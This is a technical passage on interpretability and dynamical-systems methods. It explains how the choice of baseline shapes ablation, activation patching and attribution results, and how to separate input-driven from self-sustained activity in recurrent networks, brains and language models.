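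The scale helps explain *self-repair*, in which other components seem to compensate after an ablation. Suppose a component adds 10 to a score, and a later unit always subtracts 40% of whatever the component adds. Ablating the component lowers the score by only 6, because the later unit stops subtracting 4. This smaller drop can look like compensation for the damage, even though the later unit still follows the same 40% rule.

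Ahmad and colleagues found this pattern in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 responded roughly linearly to doses between −1 and +1, and 52 of those opposed the original signal. The response leveled off beyond a full swap, so an ablation with a large dose can't be used to estimate the normal relationship. The researchers used a single true-or-false task and selected directions associated with words for truth and falsity, so the share that opposes the signal may differ for other tasks or directions.

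A replacement activation can also produce the expected behavior through a pathway the model never normally uses. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) calls such departures from the model's normal activations "pernicious" and distinguishes them from harmless ones, which have no effect on later layers. Distance from normal activations is therefore a poor guide, on its own, to whether an intervention is valid.

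### Corrupting the prompt

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another run of the model. The researcher first runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores its activations. They then run it on a corrupted prompt twice, once unchanged and once with one component's activation replaced by its stored value. If the replacement makes "Paris" more likely, the component carries relevant information.

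In activation patching, the baseline is the corrupted prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways to create one. Researchers had often added Gaussian noise to the subject's token embeddings, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. They can instead replace the subject with a similar one. With noise, the feed-forward blocks around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL appeared especially important for recalling facts. The peak in the patching effect was two to five times as high as with swapped subjects, where it barely stood out.

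Experiments on the name-completion task suggest that noise disrupts the model in addition to removing information. Certain heads normally put 58% of their attention on the correct name. When the names were swapped, these heads attended to the new correct name. With noise, they divided their attention between the two names, 26% and 21%. Restoring the earlier heads that control them recovered the model's preference for the correct name after a swap, but less than half of it after noise. Noise also made one head look harmful, although earlier research had found that this head helps.

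Zhang and Nanda recommend swapped tokens, and researchers have widely used matched prompts since. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that gave every input a fixed counterfactual, so that differences between methods couldn't come from different baselines. The choice of swap still affects which components show an effect. If the Colosseum replaces the Eiffel Tower, the prompt is still about a famous European landmark, so a component that recognizes landmarks will show no effect. That result is correct for a claim about which landmark the model recalls, but misleading for one about how the model recognizes landmarks at all.

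The result of patching also depends on its direction. In the small network where units $A$ and $B$ both copy the input, copying $A$'s value from a run with input 0 into a run with input 1 does not change the output, because $B$ is still 1 and either unit is enough. Copying $A$ in the other direction changes the output from 0 to 1. The first experiment shows that $A$ is not necessary for an output of 1, and the second shows that it is sufficient. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) therefore measures the same heads under both directions of patching and under removal.

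### Baseline inputs for attribution

Attribution methods divide a model's output among parts of its input, such as pixels or words. *Integrated gradients*, a common one, follows a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$ and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

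The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, so they explain how the output differs from the baseline output, not the output itself. For a linear model, each score is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, where $w_i$ is the weight. The table shows the score for a dark pixel with brightness 0.2 and weight 5.

| Baseline image | Pixel's value in the baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | +1 |
| Blurred copy of the image | 0.3 (average of nearby pixels) | −0.5 |
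| Average over a set of images | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Random noise | Anything from 0 to 1 | Between +1 and −4, −1.5 on average |

A pixel can support a prediction compared with a black image and oppose it compared with an average image, and both results are true. With a black baseline, black pixels always score zero, so a black object gets no credit even if the model relies on it. With a blurred baseline, uniform areas score zero because blurring leaves them unchanged, and the scores concentrate on edges and texture.

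For text, researchers apply the same formula to token embeddings, often with a padding token as the baseline. Padding makes texts equally long, and software usually hides it from the rest of the model. The padding embedding may therefore have had little or no training, and a sequence full of visible padding can be as unusual for the model as noise. Zero vectors and average embeddings are alternatives, but they may not match any actual token.

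### The baseline can decide which method wins

Researchers often compare attribution methods with a deletion test, in which they replace the highest-scoring pixels first and measure how quickly the model's output falls. This test also needs a baseline, which is the set of values that replace the pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran the test on an image classifier with more than 15 attribution methods in *Back to the Baseline*, using replacements such as black, average colors, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the replacement, so a researcher could make a favored method rank first by choosing a replacement that suits it.

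The problem exists even in a linear model. Suppose two pixels have values of 0.5 and 1 and weights of 3 and 1, so they contribute 1.5 and 1 to a score of 2.5. Replacing the first pixel with black lowers the score to 1, while replacing the second lowers it only to 1.5, so a good method should rank the first pixel higher. If the researcher instead adds noise between 0 and 1, the score rises on average by half the pixel's weight, to 4 for the first pixel and 3 for the second. Because the score is now lower when the second pixel is changed, a method that ranks that pixel higher does better on the test.

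Picard and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is among the best methods for linear models when pixels are replaced with black. They also state that when noise is added instead, the best method ranks pixels by their weights alone, highest first. The example shows that this ranking has the wrong sign, because it gives the worst score for this kind of noise. Their main point still holds, since the best order depends on the weights and pixel values with the black baseline but only on the weights with added noise.

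The reverse test starts from a baseline image and inserts the important pixels. Its rankings were more stable, but about 80% of the score came from images very unlike the training data. Replacements that removed more information tended to produce images less like the training data. Filling the gaps with realistic content doesn't solve this, because it can restore the information that was removed. For example, if a model recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, a program that fills in the background will put the snow back.

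The paper's solution is to construct an image that brings the activations just before the classifier's last layer as close to zero as possible. This gave a better balance between removing information and staying close to normal images. But it assumes that zero activation means no information, as zero ablation does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a model's components.

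### Content-free prompts

A language model's output can also need a baseline. When a prompt contains several worked examples, the model may be biased toward one answer regardless of the question. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues proposed measuring this bias by replacing the question with a content-free input such as "N/A", then dividing the model's normal answer probabilities by the probabilities it gives for that input.

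Suppose the model rates "N/A" as 70% likely to be a positive review and 30% likely to be a negative one, and rates a real review as 60% and 40%. Dividing the real review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33, or 39% and 61% after rescaling, so the answer changes from positive to negative.

However, "N/A" may itself push the model toward a positive or negative answer, and it doesn't resemble a review. In 2023, Fei and colleagues instead used random words from the task's own texts, which also corrects for preferences that the vocabulary triggers. If such words gave 55% positive in the example, the corrected answer would be 55% positive, and the label wouldn't change. Zhou and colleagues proposed averaging the model's predictions over a batch of real inputs. This avoids artificial prompts, but if 80% of the reviews in the batch really are positive, the correction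 also removes some of the model's correct tendency to predict positive.

### Choosing a baseline

A good baseline removes only what the claim is about and keeps what the claim assumes. The table applies this rule to some common claims and adds a second baseline for each.

| Claim | Main baseline | Second baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do without this component | Zero | Optimal constant |
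| The component's response to the input matters | Mean for the same position and template | Resampled from similar inputs |
| The component carries the subject's identity | Prompt with a similar subject | Prompt with a different kind of subject |
| A small circuit is enough for the task | Resampled from similar inputs | Mean |
| These pixels matter for the prediction | Average image | Blurred or black image |
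| The question determines the answer | Random words from similar questions | "N/A" |

A second baseline can reveal a problem that the first one hides. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) mainly used mean ablation to select heads for adapting models to new languages, then repeated its tests with zero ablation. Removing the selected heads still did substantial damage. But in one model, keeping only a different set of heads and zeroing the rest gave the best results in several languages, even though removing that set did much less damage. The paper suggests that other heads could do the same work, or that zeroing had removed heads that interfere.

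If only zero ablation shows an effect, the network probably depends on the component's constant output. If resampling does much more damage than mean ablation, the extra damage may come from contradictory information, since the resampled value comes from a different input. Both results are worth reporting, along with the gap between them. For the component that outputs 9 or 11, zero ablation changes the output by 10 on average and mean ablation changes it by 1, which shows that most of the component's contribution is the same for every input.

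## Separate driven from self-sustained activity in recurrent and self-feeding networks

A recurrent network computes its next state from its current state and the latest input:

$$h(t+1) = F(h(t), u(t))$$

Here $h(t)$ is the list of activations at step $t$, $u(t)$ is the input, and the weights define the rule $F$. Researchers can test for self-sustained activity by setting $u$ to zero, or holding it constant, and watching $h(t)$.

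### Finding the states a network can hold

If the input stays constant, some states may reproduce themselves exactly, so that $F(h^*, u) = h^*$. These are fixed points. A network with one unit can have several:

$$h(t+1) = \tanh(2h(t) + u)$$

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Without input, this unit has fixed points at 0 and at about ±0.96. If it starts at 0.1, it moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, then settles at about 0.96. The slope of the update at a fixed point, $2(1 - h^{*2})$, is the factor by which a small deviation is multiplied at each step. At 0 the slope is 2, so small deviations double and the point is unstable. At ±0.96 it is about 0.17, so small deviations shrink to about a sixth of their size at each step and the points are stable.

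Self-sustained activity can still carry information about earlier input. If the unit starts at −0.96 and receives $u = 1$ for three steps, it moves to −0.72, −0.42 and 0.16, then climbs to +0.96 after the input stops and stays there. If the input lasts only two steps, the unit falls back to −0.96. Its final state therefore shows whether the input lasted at least three steps.

Running a network finds only its stable fixed points. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, find the unstable ones too by minimizing a measure of how fast the state is moving. For the update above, the measure is

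$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h, u) - h \rVert^2$$

The value of $q$ is zero only at fixed points and small at "slow points," where the state barely moves and a linear approximation may still work. Starting from 0.1, the one-unit network runs to 0.96, but minimizing $q$ from the same start leads to the unstable point at 0. That point is the boundary between the two memories, so an analysis that missed it would not explain the switch.

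Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each of three input channels, which requires eight memories. They minimized $q$ from 600 states the network had visited and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory. Another 16 were unstable in one direction, and two were unstable in four. To test whether the network uses the unstable points, they gradually increased the size of a pulse. As the pulse grew, the state came closer to one of these points, then switched to the other memory.

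In another network, a constant input set the output to oscillate at one of 51 frequencies. Each frequency had its own fixed point, which existed only under the input that selected it. The same happens in the one-unit example, where holding $u$ at 1 leaves a single fixed point at 0.995. A list of fixed points should therefore always state the input that the researcher held constant.

This analysis also applies to looped language models, which run the same block of layers several times before predicting a token. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) studies Huginn, a looped model that starts from a random state and receives the same representation of the prompt on every loop. Its states tend to approach fixed points, but at different speeds for different tokens, and a later token's state can settle before an earlier one's. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*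 (2026) also examines states that circle or keep drifting instead of settling, and finds that the circling appears in the layers inside the loop too.

When a recurrent model receives the prompt again on every loop, its settled state is still partly a response to the prompt. Researchers could stop supplying the prompt after the state settles and see what remains. They could also start the model from several random states. If all of them lead to the same final state, the prompt and weights determine that state.

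### Input can switch off intrinsic activity

Subtracting the activity a network produces without input from its response to a stimulus can fail to isolate the input-driven activity, as Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2009) show in *Stimulus-Dependent Suppression of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*. They studied networks with random connections, whose overall strength depends on a factor $g$. Without input, large networks of this kind fall silent when $g$ is below 1 and are chaotic when it is above 1. In a chaotic network, two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different activity.

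In a network of 1,000 units with $g = 1.5$, the researchers gave every unit a 4 Hz sine wave with its own random phase. At an amplitude of 0.04, the units oscillated with the input but also fluctuated chaotically. At 0.2, the chaos disappeared and the activity became perfectly periodic. Subtracting the no-input recording from this periodic response would be a mistake, because the response no longer contains the chaotic fluctuations being subtracted.

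Whether the input suppressed chaos also depended on its frequency. An input with an amplitude of 0.2 eliminated chaos only between about 3 and 7 cycles per second, while an input at 20 cycles per second needed an amplitude of 0.44. The periodic part of the response grew smoothly with the input, so a researcher who looked only at average responses would miss the transition out of chaos. Since the weights were random, neither the chaos nor its suppression required training.

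Strong input doesn't always suppress chaos. Takasu and Aoyagi (2023), in *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network*, found that if too few units receive the input, it can't suppress chaos however strong it is. The share of units that must receive it depends only on how strong the chaos is without input. *Input correlations impede suppression of chaos and learning in balanced rate networks* (2022) studied networks in which strong inhibition cancels excitation. To suppress chaos in these networks, an input that is the same for all units must be much stronger than one that differs between units, because the inhibition cancels most of the shared input.

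A practical test is to run two copies of a network on the same input from different starting states. In the one-unit example with $u = 1$, copies that start at 0.1 and −0.1 differ by less than 0.001 after three steps, so the input determines the state. Without input, they end at +0.96 and −0.96. If the copies stay apart, the network's state depends on its own history, but the cause can be memory, as it is here, rather than chaos.

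### Reactivation without a stimulus

During sleep, activity in many brain circuits resembles activity during waking tasks. Krishna, Bredenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Sufficient conditions for offline reactivation in recurrent neural networks*, derive conditions under which an artificial network will do the same without any training to replay its experience. The network must contain noise, and it must keep track of something, such as an animal's position, using only information about changes, such as velocity. It must also do this nearly as well as possible. Its best update is then approximately

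$$\Delta r = \Big[\sigma^2 \nabla_r \log p(r) + D^{\dagger}\, \frac{df}{ds}\frac{ds}{dt}\Big]\Delta t + \sigma\eta$$

Here $r$ is the network's state, $p(r)$ is how often each state occurs during the task, and $\sigma\eta$ is the noise. The first term corrects for noise by moving the network toward states that are common during the task. The second term updates the state using the change in position, $ds/dt$. In this term, $f$ is the target output and $D^\dagger$ translates it into network activity.

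If the animal stops moving, the second term disappears. Noise still perturbs the state, and the first term still pulls it back toward states that were common during the task. If the variance of the noise also doubles, the network visits each state as often as it did during the task. If the variance stays the same, the formula implies a distribution proportional to $p(r)^2$, so a state that was twice as common as another during the task would be four times as common at rest.

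Krishna and colleagues trained networks to track an animal's position in a square area and, separately, its head direction. Without velocity input, the networks drifted through realistic positions and directions, although they covered the area less evenly than during the task. When the simulated animal had mostly visited a ring in the middle of the area, the resting activity also formed a ring. Untrained random networks didn't match either pattern. This is good evidence that the resting activity is learned, because it changed when the experience changed.

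The results also held without doubling the noise. Networks trained and run without noise still produced about the right overall distribution of positions, but each run explored less of the area. Adding noise to these networks made their decoded positions jump erratically. Training with noise therefore isn't necessary for the overall match, but it makes noisy resting activity smooth.

This offers another explanation for the match that Berkes and colleagues found between spontaneous and evoked activity in ferrets. A network that learned to correct noise can produce such a match without having learned to generate likely inputs. Krishna and colleagues suggest checking the order of states, since a generative model should reproduce typical sequences, while their theory predicts only how often each state occurs. This check may not be decisive, because when they trained the head-direction network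 on mostly counterclockwise turns, its resting activity partly reproduced that bias too.

### Fitting both parts at once

Neuroscientists usually can't turn off a brain region's input, so they estimate intrinsic and input-driven dynamics from the same recording. A common linear model is

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$$

where $x_t$ is the state of the recorded region, $u_t$ is the measured input and $w_t$ is noise. The matrix $A$ describes the intrinsic dynamics. Its eigenvalues show how quickly patterns of activity fade and whether they oscillate.

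If researchers leave out the input, $A$ absorbs some of its structure. Suppose $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t$, and the input changes slowly, with $u_{t+1} = 0.9u_t$ plus noise. Predicting $x_{t+1}$ from $x_t$ alone gives a coefficient of

$$\frac{0.5 + 0.9}{1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.97$$

The true system loses half of any disturbance in one step, but the fitted model takes about 20. More data wouldn't correct the error.

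Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi (2024), in *Modeling and dissociation of intrinsic and input-driven neural population dynamics underlying behavior*, developed a method that includes measured inputs and fits behavior-related dynamics first. They tested it on a simulated brain that moved a cursor in three tasks. The simulated brain was the same in every task, and the method correctly recovered the same behavior-related dynamics each time. Methods that ignored the input estimated different dynamics for each task. When targets moved around a circle at about 0.2 cycles per second, these methods estimated intrinsic dynamics with a frequency close to that.

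The researchers then analyzed recordings from the motor areas of three monkeys, using the target positions as input. Only their method found similar behavior-related dynamics in all three animals. Without the input, the estimated dynamics were close to those of the targets. However, including the input barely changed estimates of the overall dynamics, most of which may have nothing to do with the task. The true dynamics of a monkey's brain are unknown, so the evidence for the method is that it predicted behavior and neural activity better than the alternatives did.

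Activity driven by an unmeasured input can look intrinsic. A recording of 1, 0.5, 0.25 could come from a unit that halves its own activity at each step, or from a unit with no memory whose input halves at each step. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* points out that observations alone can't distinguish a purely input-driven system from a purely autonomous one. *Continuous input drives motor cortical dynamics during reaching* (Schwartz, Mao and Hasse, 2026) attributes changes in motor cortex activity to outside input, whereas earlier models attributed them to internal processing. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* found that changes in either the inputs or the internal dynamics could explain the same data, and suggests perturbing the activity to distinguish the two explanations.

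In an artificial recurrent network, the researcher knows every input and weight, so they can calculate the derivatives of the next state with respect to the current state ($\partial F/\partial h$) and the input ($\partial F/\partial u$) at any point. A fitted linear model may still be a useful summary, but they should check it against these derivatives.

### Language models that read their own output

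When a language model generates text from an empty prompt, it receives only a start token from outside. After that, it draws each token from its own predictions:

$$y_{t+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid y_1, \ldots, y_t)$$

The state of this loop is the text so far. The sequence is self-driven, because nobody supplies further input, and its content reflects what the model learned. But every forward pass is still input-driven. Models usually store some results of earlier passes to save time, but they could recompute these from the text.

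A researcher can save the generated text and run it through the model again as ordinary input, a test that isn't available for brains. Apart from rounding, the activations will be the same as during generation. So if activations differ between two kinds of generated text, the same difference will appear when the model is given those texts as input.

*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) applied the linear model from the previous section to brain recordings and five language models. For the language models, $x_t$ was the activation at token $t$ in a given layer, and $u_t$ was a compressed version of the token's embedding. The input alone explained 48% to 56% of the variance in the next activation, and the current activation explained another 26% to 33%. In rats' orbitofrontal cortex, the input explained 10% and the current activity another 73%. The paper calls the models input-dominated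 and the cortex autonomous-dominated.

For the models, this label depends on how much of the input the researcher includes. Reducing the compressed embeddings from eight numbers to two lowered the input's share in two Qwen models from 56% and 58% to 19% and 20%, which made them "autonomous-dominated." The rats' label stayed the same when the paper expanded their input from two numbers to eight. In a transformer, the full text so far determines the activations, so the "autonomous" share measures the part of the activations that the previous activation can predict but the chosen input can't.

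The paper also tested whether the models' dynamics changed when they generated an answer. In simulations, its estimate of the dominant eigenvalue was accurate when the input was independent of the state, but unreliable when the input depended strongly on it. The input does depend strongly on the state during generation, because each input token comes from the model's own output. None of the 54 tests found a significant change, but their confidence intervals were between 0.5 and 2.9 wide, so they could have missed a change much larger than the one in the rats' brains, which was about 0.016.

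A better experiment in the same paper trained three recurrent and three feedforward architectures on one decision task, to nearly the same accuracy. In a version of the task with a silent delay before the response, the eigenvalue rose more at the moment of decision in all three recurrent architectures than in any feedforward one. The task can't explain this difference, since all six architectures did the same one, but three of each kind is only modest evidence.

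### A dynamical index for generated text

In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) treat a model's activations during generation like a brain recording. They ran GPT-2-medium, which has 24 blocks, 15 times in each of five conditions, generating 256 tokens per run. At every token they recorded 32 entries of the residual stream from each of blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10.

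Ugail and Howard's index combines two measures. The first is based on how strongly slow changes dominate each series, and it is highest when that strength is at a value typical of awake brains. The second, metastability, measures how much the series' cycles of about 7 to 20 tokens move in and out of step with each other. Ugail and Howard standardize both measures over all 75 runs and average them, so an index of zero is average for this experiment.

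| Condition | Average index |
|---|---|
| Prompts that ask for reasoning or explanation | 0.41 |
| Prompts that ask for repetition | −0.58 |
| Reasoning prompts, much more random sampling | −0.19 |
| Reasoning prompts, most heads removed in blocks 20–23 | 0.17 |
| Reasoning prompts, noise added to weights in blocks 20–23 | 0.19 |

According to the abstract, the index is consistently higher for reasoning than for the other conditions. After correcting for multiple tests, however, only the difference from more random sampling was significant. The reported statistics are also inconsistent. From the paper's averages and standard errors, the $t$ statistic for reasoning against repetition should be about 7.9, but the paper reports 2.48, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

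Even with correct statistics, the design couldn't separate internal dynamics from differences in the text. The first three conditions use the same weights, so running each text through the model again would reproduce its index. A text that repeats "hello" gives the model a periodic input, so the model's activations will tend to be periodic too.

The results for the damaged models have a clearer problem, because Ugail and Howard damaged blocks 20–23 but recorded from blocks 1–10, and later blocks can't affect earlier ones within a pass. Given the same text, the recorded activations would be identical with and without the damage, so the damage can change the index only by changing which tokens the model writes. Ugail and Howard acknowledge that the effect is indirect and recommend recording from the damaged blocks and controlling for the generated tokens.

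Researchers could do both by running one fixed set of texts through the intact and damaged models and recording from blocks 20–23. They could also calculate the index from the token embeddings before any block processes them. If the conditions came out in the same order, the sequence of words would be enough to explain that order. Running the same texts through a GPT-2 with random weights would show whether the index depends on training.

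### Treating layers as time

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, look for dynamics within a single forward pass by treating the layers of Llama 3.1 8B as steps in time. They recorded the residual stream at the last token, before each attention and feed-forward block, which gives 64 steps. But each layer has its own weights, so the update is $h_{l+1} = F_l(h_l)$ with a different $F_l$ at every step. A fixed point of one layer therefore needn't be a fixed point of the next.

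The researchers plotted each residual stream entry against its rate of change from layer to layer. The paths made an average of 10.74 rotations, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers. Shuffling is a weak control, because almost any fluctuating quantity tends to circle in such a plot. The point moves right when the rate of change is positive and left when it is negative. A random-weight network is a stricter control because it keeps the order of the layers and the way each one adds to the residual stream. If its entries rotated about as often, the rotations would come from the architecture or the plot.

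Fernando and Guitchounts also tested whether activations return to their usual path after a disturbance. On one prompt, they replaced the activation at a chosen layer with points from a two-dimensional grid and tracked what happened next. Activations moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 came back toward the normal path. Those moved at layer 0 often ended up far away, and those moved at layer 31 did even worse. The abstract describes attractor-like behavior in the lower layers, but recovery in this test was best in the middle layers. The failure at layer 31 is weak evidence about stability, because almost no computation follows the last layer.

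A random-weight control with matched weight sizes would show whether the recovery is learned, but not what the activation is returning to. If the other tokens kept their normal activations, attention could copy information about the prompt back into the disturbed position, which would make the recovery input-driven. To test this, a researcher could insert the last token's activation from prompt B into a run on prompt A. If the activation returned to A's usual path, that would mean the other tokens restore the information, whereas if it moved toward the same path for every prompt, that would suggest a constant pull from the weights.
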